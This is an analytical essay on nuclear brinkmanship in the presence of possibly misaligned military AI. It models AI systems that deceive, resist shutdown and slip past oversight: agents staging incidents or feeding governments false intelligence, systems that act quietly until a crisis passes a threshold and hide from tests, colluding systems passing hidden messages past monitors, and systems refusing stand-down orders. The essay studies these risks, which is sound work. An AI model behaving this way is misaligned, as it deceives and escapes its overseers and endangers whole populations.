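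Finally, governments in a crisis already suspect each other. In Payne's simulation, players treated their opponents' accidental escalations as deliberate. In a crisis, a government may blame its rival for a strange incident that it would investigate in peacetime, so it would be less likely to suspect a system that caused the incident.

A system's chances of success do not necessarily improve as a confrontation gets worse. Forces on alert have more people on watch, and a government that expects cyberattacks may disconnect its networks and restrict access to them. The net effect probably differs between states and between kinds of system.

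### An AI agent as the third party

Writers on catalytic war have nearly always assumed that the third party who provokes it is a state or a group of people. In September 2026, Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, suggested that the third party could also be an AI agent or a group of them.

He had in mind agents that pay for their own operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines these as persistent AI systems that acquire and spend the resources they need to keep running, and that plan and act without continuing human involvement. Such an agent would use its income to rent new computers, so it could keep running if it lost any one of them.

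Simple versions already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents have their own cryptocurrency wallets and social media accounts, issue digital tokens to pay for their upkeep, and create successor agents. Some lines of agents have survived in this market and others have died out. Software can therefore cover its own running costs, at least for a while, but that is far from being able to deceive a government. An agent that struggles to pay for its computers may also have little money left for a plot.

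Panda worries more about an agent with ordinary goals, such as obtaining more computing power or competing with other agents, than about one that wants a nuclear war. He does not assume that an agent would want a war, and he thinks a reasonably well-aligned one should not. If two nuclear powers were competing to regulate advanced AI, and their rules threatened the computers an agent depends on, the agent might find a crisis between them useful, presumably because it would draw their attention and resources elsewhere. It could spread false evidence, pay people to cause trouble, or stage an incident that one state would blame on the other.

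Panda distinguishes this danger from a loss of control inside nuclear systems, such as a badly built North Korean retaliation system starting a war. A government can reduce the latter danger by keeping AI away from its weapons. The agent in Panda's argument may never touch a nuclear system. It changes what people believe, and people then decide to launch, so a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons would not stop it. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) similarly argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats.

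The threat of retaliation makes such plots unattractive to a small state, but it deters an AI agent less if the agent can abandon some of its computers and keep running on others. Panda adds that detection might not end the crisis. Without firm proof of who controls the agent, a frightened government may conclude that its adversary does.

Panda establishes a possible route to war, but he gives no probability for any of it, and some of his scenarios need generous assumptions. In one, an intelligence service trusts fabricated evidence from an agent posing as an independent analyst. Panda acknowledges that this assumes the service has no comparable AI tools to check the evidence.

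### A threshold instead of a slope

An AI system that could benefit from a crisis would not necessarily try to exploit it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, argued in a 2025 essay that writers on AI too often stop at the observation that power is useful for almost any goal. He compares the AI system to an employee who considers stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how likely she is to succeed, how bad failure would be, whether she has qualms about the method, and how satisfied she is with her job.

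A simple model keeps only three of these quantities. The system gains G if its move succeeds, loses C if it fails, and gets 0 if it does nothing. If p is its chance of success, the expected value of acting is

pG − (1 − p)C

and the system acts when this is above 0, which means

p > C / (G + C).

The formula resembles the one for a state's critical risk. A state stands firm if the chance of disaster is low enough, and the system moves if its chance of failure is low enough.

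Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 4 and C is 1, so the system expects to gain from acting only if its chance of success is above 20 percent. Suppose also that this chance is 4 percent times the crisis level, on a scale from 1 to 10. The chance is exactly 20 percent at level 5, so the system does nothing, but at level 6 it rises to 24 percent and the system acts.

The table compares this with an undirected risk that rises by 1 percentage point per level. The comparison assumes that the system's success would be a disaster for both states and that its failure would do no harm. The second assumption is optimistic, because a failed provocation could also make a crisis worse.

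| Crisis level | Chance of disaster by accident | System's chance of success | Does it act? | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 8% | No | 2% |
| 4 | 4% | 16% | No | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% | No | 5% |
| 6 | 6% | 24% | Yes | 28.6% |
| 8 | 8% | 32% | Yes | 37.4% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | Yes | 46% |

Each step through level 5 adds 1 percentage point to the danger, and the step to level 6 adds almost 24. In the earlier example, the two states had critical risks of 9.1 and 16.7 percent. If they counted only accidents, the less interested state would be willing to go as far as level 9 and its rival to level 10. In fact, the danger exceeds both states' limits at level 6, and they would have had no warning of this at level 5.

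The threshold moves with the system's circumstances. If failure costs it only 0.5, perhaps because copies of it would survive elsewhere, it needs a chance of just over 11 percent and acts from level 3. Raising the cost of failure has the opposite effect. What the system expects if it does nothing also matters. If doing nothing is worth B, the condition becomes

p > (C + B) / (G + C).

With C back at 1, a system that values its present situation at 0.5 waits until level 8 to act. A system that expects its developers to replace it, and values that prospect at −0.5, acts from level 3. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a similar problem between humans and an AI system approaching superintelligence. If the humans fear that the system will gain the upper hand, and it expects them to shut it down, both may have a reason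 to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate.

The sharp step between levels 5 and 6 is a simplification that assumes the system judges its chances of success perfectly. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith makes clear that the relevant chance is the one the AI system perceives. If its estimates were right on average but had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, it would act about 5 percent of the time at level 3, 21 percent at level 4, 50 percent at level 5 and 79 percent at level 6. An erratic system would therefore give governments some warning at lower levels that a more consistent one would not.

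### What a quiet record can show

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that one of its AI systems is misaligned and would act once a crisis reaches level 6. Ten crises then peak at level 5 without incident. A loyal system and a misaligned one would both have done nothing in these crises, so the chance of misalignment is still 10 percent.

Now suppose the government is worried about a random defect. It estimates a 10 percent chance that the system is faulty, and a faulty system misfires in 20 percent of crises at level 5. A faulty system would get through ten such crises without a misfire only about 11 percent of the time, so after the same quiet record the government can lower its estimate from 10 percent to 1.2 percent.

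Rendall and colleagues worry that apparent success in aligning AI could make governments complacent, just as states treat nuclear deterrence as if it will work forever because it has worked so far. Complacency may be more dangerous with a misaligned system. Decades without nuclear war do not guarantee future safety, but they do suggest that the yearly risk was not very high. Mild crises, however many, would provide no evidence about whether a system was waiting for a severe one.

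A government could try to fill the gap by simulating a crisis at level 8, but the test would be informative only if the system believed the crisis was real. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI systems can often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behavior as a result. A misaligned system that recognized the simulation would know it could gain nothing by acting, so it would stay quiet.

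### Are unknown aims just another kind of chance?

Someone defending Schelling could accept this model and still deny that it matters to governments. Governments don't know the system's goals or where its threshold lies, and a danger they cannot predict is a lottery to them whatever its cause. Schelling's theory needs only a lottery that neither side fully controls, so brinkmanship would work as before.

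Governments would know little about the system's aims. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, used decision theory to study the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals. He found some truth in the claim but thought it might be of limited use for prediction, because one cannot always tell which option would give an agent more power without knowing something about its final goals. A government might reasonably guess that a misaligned system would prefer to keep running, but it could not infer from this whether the system would prefer a war, a long standoff or a quick settlement.

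An unknown threshold can also look like a smooth risk. Environmental managers have a similar problem with ecosystems that may change abruptly once pollution or some other pressure passes a certain point. *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making* (2012), on the blog Pannell Discussions, argues that if managers don't know where this point is, their decision is much like one about a gradual decline, because every increase in pressure carries some chance of crossing the threshold. The blog's author told a commenter that the cliff edge becomes "more of a hill slope".

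This applies to the AI system. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the system is misaligned and that, if it is, its threshold is equally likely to be any of the ten levels. The government then estimates the chance that the system will act as 1 percent at level 1, 2 percent at level 2 and so on, the same as the accident risk in the table.

Uncertainty helps Schelling's theory more than this defense implies. If both governments knew that the system would act at level 6, his curved slope would become a cliff with a sharp edge. Both would stop at level 5, because neither would accept a 28.6 percent chance of disaster, and neither could credibly threaten to go further. They can use the system's danger to put pressure on each other only because they don't know at which level it will act.

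The system can be a source of chance even though it chooses to act. An angry leader also chooses to act, and Pauly and McDermott count his temper as a source of chance.

The weak point is the assumption that only the existence of a lottery matters. Neither side could change the odds on Schelling's roulette wheel while it was spinning, whereas the odds that a misaligned system will act depend on its prospects, which the governments change all the time. Schelling expected the danger to depend on how hard the states pressed each other, but the governments may change the system's prospects through steps that neither regards as escalation.

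Suppose that at level 5 a government lets its officers act faster on the system's warnings, as a precaution. This raises the system's chance of success from 20 to 25 percent, so it acts. The total chance of disaster rises from 5 percent to almost 29 percent, although the government has made no new threat and the crisis is still at level 5. If the government had instead restricted the system's access to government networks, it could have reduced the danger without conceding anything to its rival.

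The system can also choose when to act. Schelling's wheel spins once a day regardless of conditions, but a misaligned system could wait until a communications failure or an exhausted staff gave it a better chance. A government that estimated the danger from past accidents, which happened under both good and bad conditions, would probably underestimate it.

The system could also shape what the governments believe. In the earlier example, the state with a critical risk of 9.1 percent should concede at once if it knows that its rival will accept 16.7 percent. Suppose an AI system that prepares the state's intelligence reports convinces it that the rival will accept no more than 5 percent. The state now stands firm because it expects the rival to give way, and the rival may mistake this for a real willingness to run risks. With accurate reports, the state would have conceded and the crisis would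 not have happened.

False messages between the governments could have a similar effect, and they show most clearly how a goal-directed system differs from an accident. A broken radar can give a government false information, but the system could choose the falsehood most likely to keep the government in the contest.

Much of the defense still holds, because the cause of the danger makes little difference to a single decision based on honest information. A government deciding on its next step has to assign the danger some probability, and the formula for critical risk still shows whether that probability is too high. An AI system that nobody fully understands may well frighten a rival, who may then back down.

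The difference matters over several crises, even with honest information. In the example with an unknown threshold, one quiet crisis at level 5 rules out the five lowest thresholds, so the government can lower its estimate of misalignment from 10 to 5.3 percent. It learns nothing more from further quiet crises at that level. A government that treated the system like a faulty radar would keep lowering its estimate after each one and eventually go to level 6 with far too much confidence.

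### A system with reasons to avoid war

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has nothing to lose from the war it might cause, but the power grids and computers it depends on would be targets. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines whether China would attack American data centers to stop the United States from building superintelligence alone. The possible attacks he lists range from cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centers and power grids. The most extreme are nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics over a wide area. He reports that a small number of these could set AI development back by years, and that computing power is currently very centralized.

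The model can include this loss by giving each successful move a probability w of causing a war in which the system loses W. A success is then worth G − wW instead of G. With W = 30 and w = 5 percent, a success is worth 2.5, so the system needs a chance of success above 28.6 percent and waits until level 8. If w is 10 percent, a success is worth only 1, and the system needs a chance above 50 percent. It does not have that even at level 10, so it never acts.

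A system with short-term aims has less to lose from a war, but Carlsmith points out that it also has less reason to seek power, because it may not have time to use that power. Delaney mentions that developers could move their work to hardened underground sites or spread it across many locations, and a system that could run at those sites would have less to lose from a war.

A system that tries to avoid war may still prefer a crisis to peace. In Panda's example, the agent benefits while two governments are too busy to regulate its computers, and it would lose that benefit if they settled their dispute. Suppose that the system gains 0.1 times the crisis level each week, that the weekly chance of war is 0.05 percent times the square of the level, and that the system again loses 30 if war breaks out. At level 3 it gains 0.3 a week and expects to lose 0.135 through the risk of war. No other level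 gives it a larger net gain, and from level 7 upward it would prefer peace. Such a system would provoke the governments when they were close to a settlement and calm them when they were close to war. Panda notes that an agent could use false messages for either purpose.

If such a system holds both governments at level 3 for a year, the chance of war is about 21 percent, compared with 1.8 percent if they would have settled the dispute after four weeks at that level without it. Both governments might well still regard the system as a moderating influence, since it would help them step back from the most dangerous moments.

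## A system that turns on its own state

A misaligned system might do most of its damage to its own state, whereas the models so far have assumed that a disaster hurts both states equally. The system runs on its own state's networks and may control that state's weapons, and the people best placed to switch it off work for that government. A system that aimed to keep running could therefore have more reason and more opportunity to attack its own state than to attack the rival. The rival might then win the dispute without doing anything.

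### A danger that falls on one side

Suppose that a share s of the possible disasters strikes only the state that deployed the system, here called the fielding state, and that the rival then takes the prize. The remaining disasters strike both states. The rival's expected value from standing firm is

(1 − q)V + qsV − q(1 − s)D

and its critical risk becomes

V / ((1 − s)(V + D)).

The state that fields the system suffers in every disaster, so its critical risk is still V/(V + D). For both states, the table uses invented values of 10 for the prize and −100 for disaster. It also uses Schelling's risk of 1 percent a week.

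| Share of disasters that strike only the fielding state | Fielding state's critical risk | Rival's critical risk | Fielding state can hold out for | Rival can hold out for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 9 weeks | 19 weeks |
| 0.8 | 9.1% | 45.5% | 9 weeks | 60 weeks |

The two governments want the prize equally and fear war equally, so the rival can wait longer only because the system that might fail belongs to the other government. Once s exceeds 91 percent, the rival would accept any level of danger.

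If the rope between Schelling's two climbers would probably snap in a fall, the one who moves down the slope endangers mainly himself, and the other can wait. A government that deploys a system it cannot fully control to frighten its rival might end up in the same position. The owner of Schelling's little black box wanted his rival to know that he could not stop it, but a government in that position would do better to hide the fault.

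It could also disconnect the system, which would reduce the danger without conceding anything. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this to become a severe military disadvantage, because a modern force without AI would be no match for one with it. They describe governments losing control through a series of small decisions to automate, each of which seemed sensible because it saved time or money.

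If disconnecting the system removed the danger but halved the chance that the rival would give way, disconnecting would be worth 5 to the fielding state. Leaving the system running is worth 10 − 110q, where q is the danger, so the state should disconnect it once q passes 4.5 percent. The rival could discourage this by threatening a conventional attack, which would make it riskier for the state to weaken its own forces.

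### When the rival should be afraid

In April 1917, Germany helped Lenin return to Russia, hoping that unrest would take its enemy out of the First World War. The Bolsheviks seized power that November and gave up vast territories to make peace in March 1918. Eight months later, German sailors and soldiers mutinied, formed councils like the Russian ones and helped bring down the Kaiser. Military defeat did more than Russia's example to cause the German revolution, but a government that welcomes a rival's collapse can't assume that the unrest won't spread to its own country.

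If an AI system took over the arsenal of the state that fielded it, the rival would face the same weapons, now controlled by an opponent with no cities to lose and perhaps no reason to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state that lost control of its AI would endanger every other state. Delaney suggests that Beijing might see China as no better off if an American superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field) escaped control and took power than if the United States used it to dominate the world.

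Suppose a system that defeats its own state then has a chance t of doing the same damage, D, to the rival. The share of disasters that spare the rival becomes s(1 − t), which replaces s in the formula. If s is 0.8 and t is 0.75, the rival's critical risk falls from 45.5 to 11.4 percent. If the system always attacked the rival too, the critical risk would be 9.1 percent again and the rival would have no advantage. It would be even lower if the rival thought facing such a system was worse than a nuclear war.

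A rival therefore needs to know what the system controls. A system that ran only air defenses could leave its own state open to attack but could hardly threaten anyone far away, whereas one that managed long-range missiles could threaten distant states.

The fielding state's leaders may also escalate. Officers who saw their own drones attacking their bases during a crisis might well suspect the rival of hacking the drones, and retaliate while they still could. The state would also find it hard to reassure the rival. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that delegating decisions to AI agents may undermine reassurance even if the adversary is only unsure whether the state can take those decisions back.

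### Why the failure could be sudden and wide

A system is more likely to defeat its own state if much of the state's force turns against it at once. Human armies sometimes mutiny, but each soldier decides whether to join. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, calls this independence a safety valve. Soldiers normally obey, but they can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly unlawful. A corrupt commander therefore can't count on turning the whole force.

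Autonomous weapons weaken this check. In the "loyal wingman" arrangement that the US Air Force is pursuing, one crewed aircraft directs several drones, which replace pilots who could have hesitated or refused. A lead drone could itself divide a broad order, such as suppressing the air defenses in one area, among a swarm. If militaries automated the layers above in the same way, one person would eventually command a hierarchy of machines that carried out every order, and whoever captured that position would control the entire force. Torges adds that the danger grows long before that point, because a handful of control points is much easier to compromise than a thousand.

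Torges's main example involves machines that obey perfectly and so would carry out a corrupt order without resistance. Copies of a misaligned system could be dangerous without any order from the top, because they might all act on the same aim or flaw under the right conditions.

In an invented example, a state has 100 autonomous units and would lose control if 30 of them turned on it. Each unit has a 5 percent chance of turning in a severe crisis, so on average five will turn, no matter how many different AI models run the units. But the chance that 30 or more turn depends on the number of models. The table assumes that all copies of a model turn together and that different models turn independently.

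| Number of different models | Units running each model | Chance that 30 or more units turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 9.8% |
| 4 | 25 | 1.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 1 | Less than one in a trillion |

Adding a second model makes matters worse, because either model might fail and each runs half the force, which is enough to defeat the state. Using different models helps only when no single model runs enough units to defeat the state.

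Torges recommends a similar safeguard, based on how states control nuclear weapons. He says states should limit how much of the force any one control point can reach and avoid weaknesses shared by the whole force. He thinks commanders will accept this more readily than a rule requiring someone else to approve their orders, because it protects their control. But he expects competition to push militaries toward tightly integrated forces, since a state may feel forced to match a rival that has already automated.

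Using models from several developers may provide less variety than it seems. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect a small number of similar models to run many AI agents, because few organizations can afford to build the most advanced ones. They note, however, that newer developers have recently built competitive models more cheaply. Developers also train on overlapping data, some of it written by other models, so models from competing companies may share the same flaws. Agents can also pass problems to each other. In an experiment Hammond and colleagues describe, a single doctored image could set off harmful instructions that spread through a network of up to a million agents during routine exchanges.

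Human supervisors may not restore much independence. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury, and that AI is now at the heart of American warfighting. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that such tools can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a person formally remains in control.

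*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80 percent of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. If three supervisors each accepted a wrong recommendation 70 percent of the time and judged independently, all three would accept it 34 percent of the time. The real figure could be higher if, as Brittain-Hale and Soldaat fear, widespread use of similar AI tools reduces the variety of judgment that helps commanders notice deception and surprise.

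### When both sides field such systems

If both states rely on systems that might turn on them, each can hope that the other's will fail first. Suppose 80 percent of disasters strike only one state, and either state is equally likely to be the victim. Each state then escapes 40 percent of disasters and collects the prize, so its critical risk is 10/(0.6 × 110), or 15.2 percent. Neither has an advantage, but both will accept more risk than the 9.1 percent they would have accepted if every disaster struck both.

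Governments may also trust their own engineers more than the enemy's. If each government thinks that three-quarters of the one-sided disasters would strike the other, both critical risks rise to 22.7 percent, even though at least one government must be wrong.

Both states might also lose control in the same crisis. Developers in the two countries may have trained their systems on much of the same public data, and a communications failure that let one system turn on its own state might let the other do the same. If the systems always failed together, every disaster would be shared and both critical risks would return to 9.1 percent. Governments that knew this would be more cautious, but if the systems did fail, neither government could contain the damage.

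The systems might help each other. Hammond and colleagues use the word collusion for unwanted cooperation between AI systems. One of their examples is German gas stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose by 28 percent after they adopted it, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high. However, the higher prices benefited the stations' owners at their customers' expense, whereas two military systems that colluded would be working against their own principals. The gas stations provide no evidence about whether they would do that.

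Collusion might require secret messages. In another experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, OpenAI's GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an equally capable monitoring system 26 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5. The models succeeded much more often when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked.

In a nuclear crisis, each system could tell its own government that the other side was about to give way, which would encourage both governments to stand firm. Cooperation could also make the systems act at a lower crisis level. In the earlier threshold model, a system acted once the crisis reached level 6. If help from the other state's system added 8 percentage points to each system's chance of success at every level, both would act from level 4.

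Such cooperation would be difficult because the systems would need a channel between two hostile military networks and aims that did not conflict. A system that sought control of all available computers would have reason to fight the other one. Each would also have to guess what the other wanted. Hammond and colleagues note that negotiations often fail because each side gains by hiding what it knows, and that greater capability won't automatically solve this incentive problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated readily, but one company was running them all and most were copies of the same model, so their cooperation is weak evidence about how systems built by enemies would behave.

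### The common-enemy argument

If an AI system could threaten both states, they might cooperate against it as they would against a common enemy. Hendrycks and colleagues start from this shared danger, but they propose that states deter each other from reckless bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already close to it.

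Delaney divides the argument into three claims: that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, that it would attack American AI projects to prevent this, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He gives them probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. He also thinks cooperation is possible, because if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably be willing to limit its own AI development in return for American restraint.

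*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) suggests a friendlier form of cooperation. A state might share a technique that reliably lowered the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval, as long as the technique gave away no commercial or military secrets. The state's own safety could depend on whether its rival used the technique.

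*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much rivals would have to fear losing control before they stopped racing. In the model, two states each choose to race for superintelligence or to pause. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, and if control is lost, both states lose C. The thresholds below come from the paper's formulas and assume two equally capable states, a loser that gets nothing, and fairly low uncertainty about who will win.

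| Cost of losing control, C | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| From 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

Shared danger alone can therefore stop a race, but over a wide range the outcome also depends on trust. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race for superintelligence as a trust dilemma of this kind. A gap in capability makes a pause harder to reach. If one state is far enough ahead to win an even contest 88 percent of the time, the trailing state will race even if the leader pauses, unless C is above 3.6.

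Roussel and colleagues assume that both states have the same estimate of C, and leave unequal beliefs to future work. Suppose one government thinks C is 4 and an equally capable rival thinks it is 1. The rival will race whatever happens. The worried government will expect this and race too, because 4 is below 8.9. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Lonergan points out that the two countries have also struggled to agree on what human control of AI-enabled weapons means.

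Governments may also fear defeat more than losing control of AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes domination by an opponent as an immediate danger and misalignment as a prospective one. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, a state may accept a threat to all humanity if removing it would expose the state itself to a more likely threat. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might similarly tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. In Powell's version of critical risk, a state that considers conceding as bad as disaster will accept any risk.

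Fear might not make a government cautious. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that deep uncertainty about AI could encourage restraint but could also make leaders assume the worst and act first. It also doubts that sabotage can do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. During a nuclear crisis, disabling a rival's military AI would also look like preparation for an attack, even if the state responsible sincerely feared that the system was about to escape control.

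A state might also prefer to let its rival lose control first. The model of Roussel and colleagues assumes that a loss of control harms both states equally. If the rival's loss of control did not harm a state, and nothing else changed, the state would pause regardless of what the rival did if C were above 3.2, rather than above 8.9. It would have less reason to race because it could safely let the rival take the risk. It would also have less reason to help the rival avoid disaster.

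Suppose a state learns of a flaw that gives its rival's system a 10 percent chance of turning on the rival. With the values of 10 for the prize and −100 for disaster, and 80 percent of failures harming only the rival, saying nothing is worth 0.1 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100), or −1.2, so the state should warn its rival. If 95 percent of failures harmed only the rival, saying nothing would be worth 0.45, and the state would gain from keeping quiet. The state should therefore give a warning if more than about 9 percent of failures would spread beyond the rival. But a government that wants the prize badly may convince itself that the disaster won't spread.

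The rival might not believe the warning anyway, because an enemy planning an attack would also want it to switch off its most capable military system. To prove the danger, the state might have to reveal how its spies found the flaw. If the two governments had agreed before the crisis on how to test for such flaws, the rival could check the warning itself.

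## A system that does not stop when both sides back down

Two governments may settle a crisis while an AI system that one of them deployed keeps fighting. Conceding would then leave some risk in place, which weakens the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs.

### The assurance that goes with a threat

Schelling noted in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a threatener may give this assurance without saying so. In the next chapter, he gave an example from his own family of a threat that failed without it. He sometimes vaguely threatened to get angry if his children misbehaved. This made some impression on one child until another pointed out, "Daddy's mad already."

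Assurances are easier to give in deterrence than in compellence. Each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms that staying back is safe. But if a state demands that its rival retreat a mile, the rival cannot be sure that the state won't demand a second. Schelling thought the ideal compellent action would be one that the state could not stop once it had begun, but that stopped automatically when the rival complied. His box with the roulette wheel fits this description, but an AI system does so only if it stops when the rival complies.

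Pauly (2024), in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*, argues that even severe and believable threats can fail when the target does not believe that complying will keep it safe. He calls this the assurance dilemma, because strengthening a threat can weaken the promise of safety. In the 1990s, for example, Iraq's leaders came to believe that economic sanctions would continue however fully they complied with weapons inspections. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

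A government that frightens its rival by showing that it cannot control its AI system would face the same dilemma. The lack of control makes the threat convincing but undermines any promise to call the system off. Schelling quoted Shakespeare's Henry V, who urges the town of Harfleur to surrender while his soldiers "are in my command" and warns that he will not be able to restrain them later. The speech works only if the townspeople believe that Henry still controls his soldiers but soon will not.

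### How residual risk changes the contest

The earlier formula for critical risk gave conceding a value of 0. If a chance r of disaster remains after a state concedes, conceding is worth −rD, and the state prefers to stand firm as long as

(1 − q)V − qD ≥ −rD, which means q ≤ (V + rD) / (V + D).

Here q is the total risk of standing firm, including any residual risk that would remain after conceding. With the invented values used earlier, 10 for the prize and 100 for the loss from disaster, a residual risk of 5 percent raises the critical risk from 9.1 to 13.6 percent.

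Suppose the total risk is 12 percent. If conceding removed all of it, the state would concede, because it would avoid an expected loss of 12 and give up only 8.8, the value of an 88 percent chance of the prize. If 5 of the 12 percentage points remained after conceding, the state would stand firm, because conceding would avoid an expected loss of only 7.

In the table, a fixed share k of the danger persists after a concession, so r = kq. The critical risk is then V / (V + (1 − k)D). The last column uses Schelling's risk of 1 percent a week.

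| Share of the danger that conceding would not remove | Critical risk | State can hold out for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9 weeks |
| 0.25 | 11.8% | 12 weeks |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 18 weeks |
| 0.8 | 33.3% | 40 weeks |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |

If conceding removed none of the danger, standing firm would always be better, because it would offer some chance of the prize at no extra risk. The same would be true for the rival, so neither side would have a reason to concede.

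Residual risk does not lengthen every crisis. Suppose the states face a 12 percent danger that would end with the crisis, and an AI system adds a separate 5 percent danger that would remain whichever side gave way. The total is 16.4 percent, above the critical risk of 13.6 percent, so the state concedes, just as it would have without the system. It holds out longer only if conceding removes a smaller part of the danger, for example because the system has replaced nervous officers as the main source of risk.

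Residual risk can make both governments more stubborn, but it also gives them a shared interest in stopping the system. If the total danger is 20 percent, and 15 points of that come from a system that would carry on after either side conceded, a state that stands firm and wins can expect 0.8 × 10 − 20, or −12, and a state that concedes can expect −15. If the two governments stopped the system first, these values would rise to 4.5 and 0, so both would be much better off whichever of them got the prize.

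Neither government would lose leverage by stopping the system, because a danger that conceding cannot remove puts no pressure on either side to concede. They could also stop it without becoming allies. In this example they would probably keep arguing over the prize, since the remaining 5 percent danger is below both sides' critical risk of 9.1 percent. But a government that believed it could call off its own system might want to keep it running as a threat.

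### Why a system might carry on

An order to stop may reach the system late or not at all. An underwater drone might come up to receive messages only once a week, or the fighting might have destroyed the transmitters. Such a system would stop as soon as it received the order.

A system may also receive the order and treat it as a forgery. Engineers have good reason to design a weapon that doesn't readily accept such an order, because an enemy would gain a great deal by forging one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before any message arrives the system estimates only a 1 percent chance that the war is over. A real settlement would produce a valid-looking order 99 percent of the time, and during a war the enemy would manage to fake one 5 percent of the time. After one order, the system should still estimate only a 17 percent chance that the war is over. If the same order also arrived through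 a second channel, which the enemy would have to break into separately, the chance would rise to 80 percent. A third such channel would raise it to 99 percent.

Or the system may accept that the order is genuine but consider its task unfinished. If its instructions were to guard a strait until another unit relieved it, it might assume that a general ceasefire applied only to other units. Its government could solve this by explicitly canceling the task or sending a replacement.

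Finally, the system may have an aim that stopping would defeat, such as continuing to run or keeping two governments too busy to regulate it. Better radios and codes would not help, because the system would understand the order and have a reason to disobey it. It could also fake a more innocent problem, for example by not answering messages. The governments would have to overpower it or, if it responds to threats and offers, bargain with it. Researchers in 2025 and 2026 found that some AI models interfere with attempts to switch them off, although this varies widely with the model and its instructions, and the models may be trying to finish a task more than to survive.

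### Mines and soldiers that outlasted a war

Governments have dealt with a similar problem in naval mines, which may sink ships years after a war because nobody can order them to stop. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines banned unanchored contact mines unless they were designed to become harmless within an hour after the people who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless if they broke loose. After a war, each state had to do its utmost to remove its mines, and had to tell its former enemy where it had anchored any off the enemy's coast.

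Soldiers who receive an order to stop may not believe it. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post, quotes Schelling's remark that the United States wanted a Japanese government that could order soldiers on the Pacific islands to surrender. The Americans needed their enemy to keep some control over its forces, or the fighting might have continued island by island.

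Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer on the Philippine island of Lubang, had orders never to surrender. In 1945 he saw leaflets announcing that the war was over and decided they were a trick. He and three companions hid in the hills, raided farms and fought the islanders and the police. One companion gave himself up in 1950, and Filipino forces killed the other two in 1954 and 1972. In February 1974 a Japanese traveler found Onoda, who said he would stop only if his superior officer ordered him to. That officer, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who had become a bookseller, went to Lubang in March and read out the order. Onoda gave up his rifle more than 28 years after Japan's surrender.

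Onoda both doubted the news and considered his task unfinished. He distrusted leaflets, so more of them did not persuade him, but he accepted an order from a man he knew. His war stayed small because he had few weapons and could not leave the island. An AI system that controlled long-range missiles could destroy a settlement within hours, before anyone had worked out whose order it would accept.

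### What a joint stand-down would require

In a joint stand-down, both governments would withdraw their forces and switch them off, and each would want proof that the other had done so. A blank screen would be weak proof, because the software may be running on another computer. Inspectors would need to check for physical changes that a program cannot easily reverse, such as removing warheads from missiles and draining fuel from drones.

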